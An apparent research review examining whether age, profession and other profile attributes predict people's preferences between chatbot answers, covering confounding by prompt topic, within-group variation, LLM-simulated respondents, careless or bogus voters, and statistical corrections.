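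Caoui can detect differences in taste without knowing who the voters are. Suppose that a slow, capable model wins 60% of its comparisons with a fast, simple model and 60% with another slow, capable one. If everyone had the same tastes, making the first model slightly more capable would raise its win rate by the same amount against both. But if some people care much more about speed than others, its win rate will rise less against the fast model, because fewer of the people who chose that model will switch. A difference between the two increases therefore shows that tastes vary.

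Fitting this to about 85,000 English-language comparisons from 2024 and 2025 gave very different results for ability and style:

| Feature | Variation in taste between prompts on the same topic | Variation in taste between people |
|---|---|---|
| Higher coding scores | 0.15–0.18 | 0.03 |
| Higher knowledge scores | 0.09–0.12 | 0.05 |
| Bold text | 0.05–0.09 | 0.62 |
| Tables | 0.19–0.30 | 0.97 |

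The figures are standard deviations, which can be compared within a row but not between rows because the features have different units. People broadly agreed on how much ability matters, though this depended on the question. Tastes in formatting varied much more between people than between prompts. If the same pattern holds between groups, differences that remain after controlling for the questions are more likely to concern style than ability.

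However, like Fradkin and colleagues, who also used Arena votes, Caoui can't link these tastes to particular groups. Some of the variation between people probably isn't personal, either. Arena's 2025 data identify users only within a session, and the 135,634 comparisons came from 115,372 sessions, so most of these "people" voted only once, on one prompt. If something about the prompt affects the vote but isn't captured by the three scores, its effect can be wrongly attributed to the voter's taste. The 2024 data are slightly better, with about two comparisons per user.

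The opposite mistake is possible too, because prompts can express preferences. In Caoui's example, a request for a concise Python script reveals a dislike of long answers. The analysis attributes that dislike to the prompt, but the person may want short answers to everything. If older people ask for short answers more often, controlling for the full wording of their prompts will remove a real difference in what they want.

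Arena's users also ask an unusual mix of questions. Coding and mathematics made up 21% of their English-language prompts, compared with 5.1% of ChatGPT conversations in 2025. Caoui therefore reweights the topics to match ChatGPT's when estimating how much ordinary users gain from better models. For convenience, Caoui assumes that every user asks the same mix of questions. With profile data, an analyst could use a separate mix for each group.

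### What the remedies give up

The most direct way to remove the confounding is to show everyone the same prompts and answers. Prolific's pilot came close by giving all participants the same six tasks, and the studies of doctors, patients and trained readers used shared material. But people then judge answers to questions they may never have asked. A retired teacher comparing two ways to configure a server might choose the tidier answer because she has no server to try them on. This could exaggerate differences in taste for style and hide disagreements that appear only when people need the answer. The results also depend on who chooses the prompts.

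Matching uses the questions people chose to ask. For example, an analyst can pair older and younger users who asked almost the same thing and compare their votes, ideally on the same pair of models. Questions without a match are dropped, and these may be the ones most typical of a group. A comparison of lawyers with everyone else would lose many requests to draft court documents and keep many requests to polish an email. Close matches are also scarce, so estimates can be imprecise. With seven religious and seven non-religious people voting on one pair of models, the difference in a model's win rate between the two groups would have a standard error of about 27 percentage points.

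Statistical controls use all the votes and don't change how people use the site. But their estimate is for an artificial situation in which both groups ask the same mix of questions. In the example at the start of this section, giving older users the younger users' mix would raise A's win rate among them from 45% to 60%, closing the whole gap. The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the questions are described, as Scale's broad topics show, and it relies on guesswork where one group asks things that the other never does.

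A study can't randomly assign people's age or profession, but it can randomly assign the topics they ask about, so that younger and older participants face the same mix on average. Participants would still write their own prompts, which is more natural than judging answers to identical prompts. But someone told to ask about a health problem they don't have can't tell whether the advice would have helped. PRISM's guided conversations are a milder version, since participants had to cover all three types but chose the subjects themselves. This kept the conversations more natural but removed less of the confounding.

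A study could combine free use with shared prompts by having the groups exchange questions. Younger and older people would first vote on answers to their own prompts, as users do on Arena or Scale's platform. Each group would then judge the same pairs of answers to the other group's prompts, without seeing the original votes. Suppose younger people chose model A's answers 60% of the time on their own prompts, and older people chose them 45% of the time on theirs. If the two rates switched when the groups exchanged prompts, the questions would explain the difference. If each group kept its original rate, taste would explain it. People wouldn't know the circumstances behind the other group's questions, so the exchange would work better for a request to explain inflation than for a question about how to answer a brother who wants to borrow money.

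## How well does a profile predict one person's preferences?

A profile is a weak guide to which answer a particular person will prefer, even when the groups really differ. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of one and 50% of the other prefer model A to model B. If you know nothing about a user, the best guess is A, which will be right 55% of the time. Learning the user's group doesn't improve on this, because A is still the better guess for the first group and as good a guess as B for the second.

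Knowing a user's group improves a guess about which model they prefer only when the two groups' majorities favour different models. In the earlier example, 60% of younger users and 45% of older users chose A. Guessing A for younger users and B for older users is right 57.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for guessing A every time. Knowing the age group therefore adds only one correct guess in twenty, even though the 15-point gap between the groups is much larger than the typical effects of age or profession estimated above.

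### Differences between groups and within them

Between-group variation is how far apart the groups' averages are, and within-group variation is how far people differ from their own group's average. A profile can account only for between-group variation.

Suppose A leads B by an average of 70 Elo points among younger people and trails by 35 among older people, but the lead varies from person to person within each group with a standard deviation of 200 points. Then 36% of younger people would prefer B, and 43% of older people would prefer A. If an analyst picked one person from each group at random, A's lead would be larger for the younger person only 64% of the time. Age would explain about 6% of the variation in individual leads.

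The same difference matters far more when predicting a group's average than when predicting one person's vote. Suppose younger users have a true win rate of 60%, but an analyst predicts the overall rate of 52.5% for them. For a single vote, the average squared error is 0.2456. Predicting 60% lowers it by only 2%, to 0.2400, because nearly all the error comes from not knowing how this one person will vote. For the average of 200 votes, individual differences mostly cancel out, and predicting 60% lowers the error by 82%, from 0.0068 to 0.0012.

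Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, apply this reasoning to judgements about whether a text is offensive. They write each judgement as

judgement = how people in general see the text + shift for the person's profile + the person's own departure

Averaging over many people with the same profile shrinks the differences that the profile doesn't explain, but leaves the shift associated with the profile. In three datasets, no single attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people judged the same text. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

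Wang and colleagues then had language models predict the judgements, with and without profiles. For individual people's judgements, the models' average balanced accuracy (50% is chance) was 58.7% without profiles and 58.8% or 58.9% with them, depending on the method. When the models predicted the average of everyone's judgements of a text, profiles cut the squared error by up to a third, from 0.191 to 0.128.

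Part of that second gain has little to do with knowing who each person is. Wang and colleagues were surprised to find that profiles improved the models' estimates of how people in general would see a text, and that average is the same whichever person the model is asked about. Perhaps considering many different readers made the models less likely to settle on one extreme view.

What offends someone should also be easier to predict from a profile than many of their other preferences. Their background probably matters more to whether a remark about religion offends them than to whether they want a recipe as a list.

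### A ranking for each user

If people within a group differ so much, a platform could rank the models separately for each user instead of for each group. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) did this with public Arena data. Only 115 of the 13,383 users had cast at least 25 votes. For each of them, the researchers scored up to 20 models, both by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all of the user's votes at once and by calculating Elo ratings, which start every model at the same score and adjust the scores of the two models compared after each vote.

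Gârbacea and colleagues compared each user's ranking of models with the overall ranking using rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.43 with Elo ratings and 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores. With Bradley–Terry scores, 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. They conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

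Sampling noise could explain much of this low correlation. The users asked an average of 59 questions each, which gives each of 20 models about six comparisons. The standard error of a model's score is then about 140 Elo points. If everyone had identical tastes, and the models' true strengths had a standard deviation of 120 points, a typical user's ranking would have a correlation of about 0.64 with the true one, or about 0.48 for a user with 25 votes. The observed correlation of 0.43 is lower, so there may be some real differences in taste, but noise could account for most of the gap between 0.43 and 1.

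The near-zero Bradley–Terry result is hard to attribute to taste. The Elo ratings used the same votes, and if people's preferences were truly unrelated to the overall ranking, the Elo ratings would be too. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that the Bradley–Terry model is more sensitive to individual differences, but more likely it failed because there were so few votes. A language model that wins 70% of the time has about a 12% chance of winning all six of its comparisons, and if it does, its estimated Bradley–Terry score is infinite.

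The study's significance tests compare the average correlation with zero, which is the wrong comparison here. A better baseline would come from simulating votes for the same users and the same pairs of models, using the overall ranking to decide the winners. The difference between the simulated and real correlations would show how much people's tastes vary.

Gârbacea and colleagues also tried to predict a user's scores from the topics and writing style of the user's prompts. For the Elo ratings, the error was 35% lower than when they predicted the average scores for everyone, and for the Bradley–Terry scores it was 12% lower. But they tested this on only 18 users and chose the prediction program's settings by its results on the same 18, so the gains are probably overstated. The data contain no profiles, so they can't show whether age or profession would have helped.

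### PRISM-X

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested profiles directly in *PRISM-X*. In September 2025 they invited back 530 people from 52 countries who had taken part in PRISM about two years earlier. The researchers therefore already had each person's demographic details, description of how AI should behave, and ratings of earlier answers.

Each participant compared four versions of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, without knowing which was which:

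- a generic version
- a version with information about the user in its instructions
- a version with further training on the pooled ratings of PRISM participants
- a version with similar training that also used a short numerical code for each participant, learned from that person's own ratings

The information given to the second version varied at random between participants. For some participants, it received only demographic facts, such as age, gender and employment status. For others, it also received a summary that GPT-4o had written from the person's self-description, past conversations and ratings. It never received the self-description alone. The researchers also varied whether this version ran on the same small Llama model as the other three or on a larger one.

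To learn the personal codes, the training minimised

loss = α × loss with the person's own code + (1 − α) × loss with a generic code

where α sets the balance between the two. Each loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write the answers people preferred and less likely to write the ones they rejected. The generic code is there for users who haven't rated anything.

Participants wrote a prompt, picked the best of four models' first responses, then talked with all four models for at least two minutes. They then ranked the models and rated each conversation from 0 to 100. They did this once for each of PRISM's three types of conversation and once about their emotional wellbeing.

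| Version | Information about the user | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | None | about 59 |
| Instructions with demographics | Age, gender, employment status and similar facts | 52 |
| Instructions with a summary | Demographics, self-description, past conversations and ratings | 59 |
| Trained on pooled ratings | None | about 64 |
| Trained with personal codes | The person's own past ratings | 65 |

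The figures marked "about" come from the differences that Kirk and colleagues report between versions. People who received the demographic version rated it about seven points below the generic one, while the summary version roughly matched the generic one. The seven-point gap is larger than either trained version's advantage over the generic model, although Kirk and colleagues call the differences between the instructed versions minimal and mostly report them together.

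Length explains part of the result. The instructed versions' first responses averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic version and 355 for the trained ones. A response's odds of being chosen rose 57% with each additional 100 characters. After Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, the instructed versions no longer did significantly worse in participants' choices and rankings. The experiment therefore shows no visible benefit from demographic facts, but it doesn't prove that they mislead a model about what someone wants. Kirk and colleagues add that the same facts might be more useful with better instructions or a more capable model.

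Past ratings helped mostly by showing what people in general like. The personal codes added only 1.5 points over pooled training. For first responses, participants chose the version with personal codes in 31.8% of trials and the pooled version in 28.5%. Both trained versions wrote longer, more specific and more flattering answers than the others, and participants rewarded all three qualities.

The personal codes may have been based on too little data. PRISM participants had each given only about 49 ratings, and the models they rated were two years old by the time of the new experiment. Changing tastes are a less likely explanation, because when participants reread their 2023 descriptions of how AI should behave, 92% agreed that the descriptions still reflected their preferences.

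### Simulated users in PRISM-X

Kirk and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating each participant from their demographics, self-description and stated values. In one version, it read the participant's four real conversations and ranked the models. In a harder version, it held its own conversations before ranking the models.

The simulated users reproduced the overall results well. The models' strengths had a correlation of 0.99 with those from the human rankings when GPT-4o read the real conversations and 0.98 when it held its own, although with only four models a high correlation is easier to reach. For individuals the results were much worse:

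| Method | Named the person's favourite model |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 25% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 32% |
| GPT-4o after reading the person's conversations | 40% |
| The person's own ratings from the same trial | 69% |

The last row is a realistic upper limit, because people's own ratings and rankings often disagreed even within a few minutes. The baseline should be higher than 25%, because an analyst who knows nothing about a person can still guess the most popular model. The odds in the study imply that participants ranked the version with personal codes first in about a third of trials. Guessing that version every time would therefore have predicted people's first choices about as well as having GPT-4o hold a conversation in the person's place.

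Some of the simulated users' errors came from the order of the models on the list rather than from anything about the person. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the first model on the list best 45% of the time and the last one 7% of the time. The real participants ranked the model in each position best between 23% and 29% of the time. Because the order was random, this bias largely cancelled out in the overall ranking, but it could still make the prediction for any one person wrong.

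### Combining many attributes

Tests of one attribute at a time may understate how well profiles predict preferences, because each person has many attributes at once. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) combines attributes such as education, political ideology, age, gender, race and sexuality to predict which texts each person would label as hateful or toxic. Its program turns each combination of attributes into a list of numbers. During training, it moves two people's lists closer together when they give the same text the same label, and further apart when they disagree.

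The table compares this program's F1 scores with those of a program that reads only the text and learns from the majority's labels. An F1 score is higher when a program finds more of the texts that a person labelled hateful or toxic and flags fewer other texts. A perfect score is 1. Each row uses a different text encoder, the component that turns the text into numbers.

| Text encoder | Hate speech, text only | Hate speech, with profile | Toxicity, text only | Toxicity, with profile |
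|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 0.415 | 0.725 | 0.486 | 0.645 |
| BERT | 0.698 | 0.708 | 0.593 | 0.629 |
| RoBERTa | 0.702 | 0.710 | 0.613 | 0.645 |

Zhang and Çöltekin base their main conclusion on the first row, where profiles seem to help greatly. In the other rows, the gain is about 0.01 for hate speech and 0.03 to 0.04 for toxicity. The large gain in the first row is therefore due more to the text-only program's poor performance with that encoder than to what the profiles added.

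In the hate-speech data, at least 2,262 of the 2,263 people in the test had also labelled texts used for training, as had about two-thirds of those in the toxicity data. A combination of eight attributes may belong to only one or two people in the dataset, so the program could learn an individual's habits and identify that person by the profile. This would not help it predict how someone new would label a text.

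Even so, the study gives reasonable support for sharing information between similar people when each has given few labels. With Sentence-BERT, a program that learned a separate set of predictions for each person scored 0.608 for hate speech, compared with 0.725 for the program that used profiles. Most people had supplied about 20 labels or fewer for training, which is very little data for learning one person's views.

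### When a language model fills in the group

A service without enough votes from a group could use a language model to predict how a member of that group would judge an answer. The prediction would depend on what the model learned about the group in training, which may be a stereotype.

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 open models rate how polite, intimate or offensive a text was on a five-point scale, first without a profile and then as a member of a particular group. They compared the spread of the predicted ratings with the spread of real ratings from that group.

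Without a profile, instruction-tuned models gave ratings closer to those of white raters than to those of Black or Asian raters, and closest to those of people with a college degree. Adding a profile made little difference on average, but it improved predictions for some groups and worsened them for others. When told to rate offensiveness as a Black person, these models gave ratings further from those of real Black raters than they did without a profile. The error grew by as much as if about 30% of the predicted ratings had moved one step further from the real ones.

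This may be because the profile shifted the models' ratings by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found texts 0.052 more offensive than raters in general did, but the profile raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women differed from the average by only 0.003, but the profile moved the ratings by 0.039. Asian raters found emails slightly less polite than average, but the profile made the models rate the emails as more polite.

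When Occhipinti and colleagues used versions of the models from before instruction training, profiles helped every group, so that training may be why profiles did not help every group with the later versions. Larger models matched people's preferences better overall, but profiles did not help them more than they helped smaller models.

Commercial models can fail in a similar way when they answer surveys. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, December 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. They were least accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Similarly, the models in *Population Fidelity* (2026) beat an average that used no demographic information in only 7 of 164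 tests of accuracy.

A model can predict the difference between groups correctly and still be less accurate than the overall average. Suppose that 55% of one group and 45% of another support a policy, and overall support is 50%. A model that predicts 65% and 55% gets the difference exactly right but is off by 10 points for each group, while predicting 50% for both would be off by only 5.

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) separates these two kinds of error. It measures a prediction's accuracy as the number of real group members a pollster would have to interview to match it. Predicting a survey's overall result for every group was worth 15 interviews. Eleven recent models, asked without any survey results, were worth between 6 and 27. When the researchers included the overall result in the question, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, rose from 27 to 163, and the weakest rose from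 6 to 36. The models therefore contain useful information about how groups differ but are unreliable about the overall level. For groups that hardly differ, such as men and women, the overall result alone was worth 179 interviews, compared with 34 for the best model without survey results.

Recent models also usually get the direction of a difference right. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 got the direction right for 79% to 83% of 382 group differences in opinion surveys, with answers that showed no difference counted as half right. A statistical model based on demographics scored 77%.

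Predicting the size of differences between groups is harder. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a report for the Pew Research Center, found that simulated respondents tended to exaggerate these differences. But *Necessary for What?* (2026) found that models made groups look too much alike, especially in their attitudes. Both could be right, since Ratto found that differences were exaggerated on some topics and understated on others. A developer can't fix this by shrinking all the predicted differences by the same amount.

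These tests all use survey opinions, which people have written a great deal about. People have written much less about which groups like bullet points, so the models probably have even less to draw on when they predict preferences between chatbot answers.

Simulating a group and predicting its members also require different guesses. If 60% of a group prefers A and the rest prefer B, guessing A for everyone is right 60% of the time but makes the group look unanimous. Guessing A for a random 60% of people and B for the rest reproduces the split but is right only 52% of the time. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) found this kind of conflict in practice. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), simulated respondents agreed with each other more than real people did. A developer who relied on them would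 underestimate the variation within groups, which is what makes profiles weak predictors.

A related problem arises when a chatbot changes its answers based on its user's profile. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same questions with different signs of who was asking, such as a name, a direct statement or an earlier conversation. Direct statements led to larger differences between groups than subtler signs did. In one example, Google's Gemma 3 answered "yes" to a health question when it was given no information about the user, but "no" when the user stated a gender, whether female, male or non-binary. The model can't have been responding to the needs of one gender, because all three got the same changed answer.

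### A new user

The best argument for profiles is that they are available before a new user's first vote, when there are no past choices to predict from, and using them to make a slightly better guess takes little effort. A platform could start from the preferences of similar users and rely on the profile less as the person's own votes came in, much as partial pooling does for small groups.

How well a profile predicts a person's preferences depends on how alike the members of a group are. In the example with a standard deviation of 200 Elo points within each group, knowing a new user's age removes about 6% of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about that person's preference between A and B, while a single vote by the user on that pair removes about 20%. If the standard deviation within groups were only 50 points, age would remove about half of the uncertainty and one vote about 4%, so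 a profile would be as informative as many votes.

Most of the evidence points to large differences within groups, including Wang and colleagues' ceiling of 6.2% and the finding that knowing a voter's profession barely improved predictions of the votes in Scale AI's data. Both results somewhat understate how well profiles predict stable tastes, because the same person may vote differently on another day.

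Results from surveys are more encouraging. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review, describes a study in which a model correctly predicted 60.4% of people's answers from demographic facts and 72.8% when it also had their other survey answers and an interview. People who took the survey twice gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. Although 60.4% is about three quarters of that retest rate, always guessing the most common answer might also score close to 60%. Without that baseline, the first figure shows little about how much the profile helped.

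None of these studies directly tests the argument for new users. A direct test would use strangers' profiles to predict their choices between chatbot answers, then check whether the overall average predicts them as well. PRISM-X comes closest, and demographic facts did not improve on the generic model there. Neither did summaries that included people's own descriptions of what they wanted, so asking new users about their preferences isn't a proven alternative. Training on everyone's ratings did help, and it requires no information about the new user.

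The evidence therefore suggests that broad attributes such as age may improve a first guess only slightly, if the estimate comes from real votes by the group. A narrower attribute can help much more when it bears directly on the choice. In the fiction study, general readers preferred the AI passages written from instructions, but readers with a graduate degree in creative writing usually preferred the human ones. Someone who knew about the degree and guessed the human passage would have been right about 73% of the time for these readers, compared with 27% for someone who assumed they shared the general preference.

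## How far can the group results be trusted?

General findings about groups are more reliable than claims about how one group judges one model. The evidence that age affects preferences comes from data on 28 models, while Magistral's tenth place among older Britons comes from roughly 160 comparisons involving that model. Both kinds of result will be misleading if the voters are unlike the people they are meant to represent, or if their profiles are wrong.

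### Voters unlike the rest of their group

In September 2025, Scale AI's users had a median age of 31, and 7.4% were 55 or over. A quarter lived in North America, so if the age mix was the same everywhere, North Americans aged 55 or over made up less than 2% of users. Scale AI also reports that 88.6% had a college degree. But that total includes the 32.0% in its "college" category, who were still studying, so the share who had finished a degree could be as low as 57%.

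Weighting can correct the share of older voters in a sample, but it can't make those voters typical of older people. Suppose that 10% of people over 55 are at ease with computers and choose model A over model B 60% of the time, while the other 90% choose A 40% of the time. Older people as a whole then choose A 42% of the time. A site for freelance AI trainers attracts only those at ease with computers, so its older users choose A 60% of the time. If younger people choose A half the time, both on the site and elsewhere, the site's data will show older people choosing A more often than younger people do, when they actually choose it less often.

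| | Share of older people | A's overall win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 35% | 47.2% |
| Site, without weights | 7.4% | 50.7% |
| Site, weighted to match the population | 35% | 53.5% |

Weighting nearly doubles the error because it gives more influence to the least typical voters. Collecting more votes from the same kind of people would narrow the margin of error, but the estimate would still be wrong.

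Weighting works if, within each group, the decision to take part is unrelated to preferences. On Scale's platform, people decide whether to become contributors, then whether to use the chat application, and then whether to accept each comparison, which they can skip before seeing the answers. Someone in a hurry may skip more often and also prefer shorter answers.

Pollsters face the same problem with opt-in surveys, which anyone can sign up to take. Langer Research (2026), a polling firm, lists eight studies in which statistical adjustments did not consistently make such surveys more accurate. It also lists six studies, including two of those eight, in which relationships between variables sometimes differed from those in random samples. A group effect is one such relationship, between a profile and a vote. In Pew Research Center's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*,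 the pollster Courtney Kennedy says that opt-in polls may measure the opinion of all adults well but still be wrong about young adults. An accurate overall ranking therefore doesn't guarantee accurate group rankings.

Pew avoids the problem by mailing invitations to randomly chosen home addresses and letting people answer by phone, which is slow and expensive. A comparison site could use random recruitment just to check the results from its own voters. The survey firm SSRS describes using a parallel random sample this way to detect bad opt-in data. If 500 randomly recruited older people each judged one pair of answers from A and B, the standard error of A's win rate would be about 2 percentage points. That is small enough to detect the 18-point error in the example, but not an error of 3 points.

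### Wrong profiles

Some profiles are wrong because users lied on a form that nobody checked, perhaps on a site that paid for votes, as Yupp did. Others are out of date, or software has put the user's job in the wrong category. When such mistakes have nothing to do with preferences, they make groups look more alike than they are. For two groups,

observed gap = true gap × (1 − e₁ − e₂)

where e₁ is the share of people labelled as group 1 who belong in group 2, and e₂ is the reverse. In the running example, 60% of younger users and 45% of older users choose A. If 10% of the people under each label belong under the other, the observed rates are 58.5% and 46.5%, and the gap shrinks from 15 points to 12. Detecting the smaller gap as clearly would take 56% more votes.

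Gu and colleagues had a language model sort job titles into 12 professions but report no error rate. If 15% of the people in each category were misclassified and voted like the average user, each profession's measured difference from the average would shrink by 15%. The typical shift in win rate, estimated earlier at 2 percentage points, would then have a true value of about 2.4. Sorting errors are therefore unlikely to be hiding a large average effect. An analyst could estimate the error rate to within about 5 percentage points by checking 200 titles by hand, and then correct for it.

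Scale AI says it can verify each user's country, education, profession, language and age through Outlier, the platform where its contributors work, and it allows each person only one account. These measures don't help if someone else later takes over the account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, including an advertisement with a screenshot of an Outlier dashboard. Anyone who buys such an account votes under the seller's profile. But buyers presumably want paid work, and Scale doesn't pay for these votes, so they may seldom vote.

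### Careless voters who claim to be in the same group

Mistakes do more harm when they cluster in one group. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports on a Pew survey of 11,114 American adults from an online opt-in sample. The survey included trap questions whose true answer was almost certainly no. For example, 10% of respondents said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used a social network that doesn't exist. In all, 18% answered yes to at least one of the trap questions.

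People who claimed to be under 30 or Hispanic were especially likely to fail. The failure rate was 22 percentage points higher among self-described Hispanic respondents than among white ones. Careless people may claim to belong to groups that researchers want to recruit, or answer yes when a form asks whether they are Hispanic, so Mercer warns against concluding that young or Hispanic people answer carelessly. In an earlier opt-in survey by Pew Research Center, 12% of respondents who said they were under 30 also said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

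Careless respondents also tend to pick the first option. Putting an answer first raised its share by an average of 11 points among 18- to 29-year-olds and 3 points among people aged 65 or over. Placing each model on the left or right at random prevents this habit from favouring either model, but the habit still pulls win rates towards 50%. If 65% of honest voters of every age prefer A, but 20% of the votes labelled "young" come from people who always pick the answer on the left, A's win rate among "young" voters falls to 62%.

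A false gap can be much larger if careless voters favour one model. If they choose whichever answer finishes first, and B is always faster, A wins only 52% of the "young" votes but still 65% of the older ones. The site would then report a 13-point age gap that doesn't exist. Hiding the models' names doesn't prevent this, because voters can still see which answer finishes first.

Mercer compared three ways of removing careless respondents: using the trap questions, using a commercial service that tests people before the survey starts, and keeping only people whose name and address matched a voter record.

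| Screening | Respondents removed | Answered yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | Average first-option effect | Harris's lead among Hispanic voters in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 7% | 7 points | 9 points |
| Trap questions | 18% | 1% | 3 points | 8 points |
| Commercial service | 48% | 2% | 4 points | 16 points |
| Voter records | 64% | 12% | 9 points | 19 points |

Matching to voter records made the data worse, mostly because it removed careful people who had declined to give their name and address. Only 3% of those who declined answered yes to nearly everything, compared with 12% of those who agreed. A comparison site that counted only users willing to prove their identity might lose careful users in the same way. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026), a literature review, warns that excluding too many people can distort the findings.

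Harris's lead among Hispanic voters ranged from 8 to 19 points depending on how respondents were screened, even though every version was weighted to match the population. An analyst who uses only one kind of screening may therefore mistake its effect for a group effect.

HUMAINE used a language model to check conversations for low-effort messages and removed people after three warnings. According to *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, this affected less than 1.6% of the sample. The model checked only what people typed, so it would have missed someone who chatted normally and then voted at random. Scale's voters are unpaid, so they have less reason to rush. Scale's paid work has a worse record. Futurism, citing internal documents that the magazine *Inc.* obtained, reports that contributors flooded one Scale programme with gibberish and AI-generated text in 2023 and 2024.

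### Votes from chatbots

Some survey respondents now have a chatbot write their answers. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded keystrokes and pasted text from 250 people in mid-2025. They suspected AI use by more than 80% of participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and fewer than 10% on Prolific, which also supplied HUMAINE's participants. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* used a similar method on 928 Prolific participants and found that about 9% had outsourced their writing. In its simulations, undetected cheating at this level could shrink measured effects by 10% and raise the required sample size by up to 30%.

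Using a chatbot for writing is less of a problem on a comparison site. Someone who has a chatbot write the prompt can still read both answers and choose honestly, although the prompt no longer shows what that person would have asked.

An AI agent that completes the whole task is a bigger threat, since it may invent both the profile and the vote. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, distinguish an agent that a person sends to one survey from an agent that maintains its own account on a panel, which is much harder to build. Estimates of how common agents are differ greatly. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a 2026 study of 5,200 respondents on ten platforms, detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and in 1% or less elsewhere. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey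 platforms*, also from 2026, 6% to 41% of participants failed AI-detection tests, depending on the platform.

The higher figures probably include some careless humans. Only 2.4% of people tested in person failed, but people taking a survey at home for money may be less attentive. The lower figures come from an interested party, Prolific, which funded the study, built its detector and employs two of the authors, including the lead author. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the detector classified all 249 trial surveys correctly. But the political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outsiders can't check the results, because Prolific has not given them access to the tool.

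The Prolific-funded study also found that differences in the quality of human answers between platforms were several times larger than the effect of agents or AI-assisted writing. So far, then, careless people are probably a greater danger to group results than AI is. That could change quickly. Andrew Gordon, the lead author, told Retraction Watch that he would not confidently predict even the next couple of months.

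A site can guard against both by occasionally showing a pair in which one answer is nonsense, or repeating an earlier pair with the sides swapped. It can then compare how often each group fails these checks, and publish the group effects with and without the users who failed.

### Ten votes from one person

Two votes from the same person are usually more alike than votes from two strangers. If A and B are evenly matched overall, two strangers' votes on the pair will agree half the time. With a within-user correlation of 0.1, two votes from one user will agree 55% of the time, so the second vote adds less information than a stranger's would.

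If every user casts m votes and the within-user correlation is ρ (the Greek letter rho), the variance of the overall win rate is larger than it would be for independent votes by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 10 votes per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 1,000 votes carry as much information as about 526 independent ones. The standard error is 1.38 times (the square root of 1.9) what it would be if all 1,000 votes were independent.

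A test that treats the votes as independent uses the smaller standard error. With a 5% threshold, it then gives a significant result in more than 15% of comparisons between groups that don't differ. In the running example, the gap between 200 younger and 200 older votes was about 3 standard errors. If 20 people in each group had cast ten votes each, the same gap would be only 2.2 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap that large about once in 35 tries instead of once in 400.

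A few heavy users make the problem much worse. If 90 people vote once and ten people vote 91 times each, the average is still ten votes per person. But the average *vote* comes from someone who cast about 83, so m is about 83. The factor rises to 9.2, and the 1,000 votes are worth about 109 independent votes.

Scale's finding that profession affects preferences after controlling for topic would lose its significance if repeated votes had inflated the test statistic by about 25%. If the correlation between one person's votes is 0.1, that would happen if the average vote came from someone who cast 3.5 votes, which is plausible even though most users cast three or fewer. But someone who prefers model A to model B need not prefer C to D, so the correlation across many pairs of models may be far below 0.1. At 0.02, the average vote would have to come from someone who cast 13.5. Gu and colleagues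 don't mention any adjustment for repeated votes.

Repeated votes by the same person are probably less of a problem in HUMAINE. People answered five questions about each conversation, so its 119,890 judgements come from about 24,000 conversations, and the number of conversations is the better measure of sample size. By June 2026, participants had cast about two decisive votes each on average. If the correlation between one person's votes were 0.1, that would raise the variance by only about 11%, unless a few people cast many more votes than the rest.

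Analysts can correct for repeated votes by bootstrapping whole users. They draw users at random, with replacement, until they have as many as in the original sample, keeping each user's votes together. They refit the ranking on the new sample, repeat both steps a few hundred times, and measure how much the group effects vary. Scale bootstraps its margins of error but doesn't specify whether it redraws users or individual votes.

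### A table with 616 results

With 28 models and 22 groups, there are 616 group effects to test. If none were real, about 31 would pass the 5% threshold by chance. HUMAINE's partial pooling prevents some of these false positives by shrinking noisy estimates, but fitting a separate ranking to each group doesn't provide this protection.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here an effect passes only if chance would produce one that large less than once in 12,000 tries. Xu and Malkin use the Šidák correction, which is almost identical. Both corrections keep the risk of any false positives to about 5% or less, but they miss many real effects. If each model's score in a group has a standard error of 27 Elo points, as estimated earlier for a separate ranking, either correction raises the smallest effect that passes from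 53 points to about 106.

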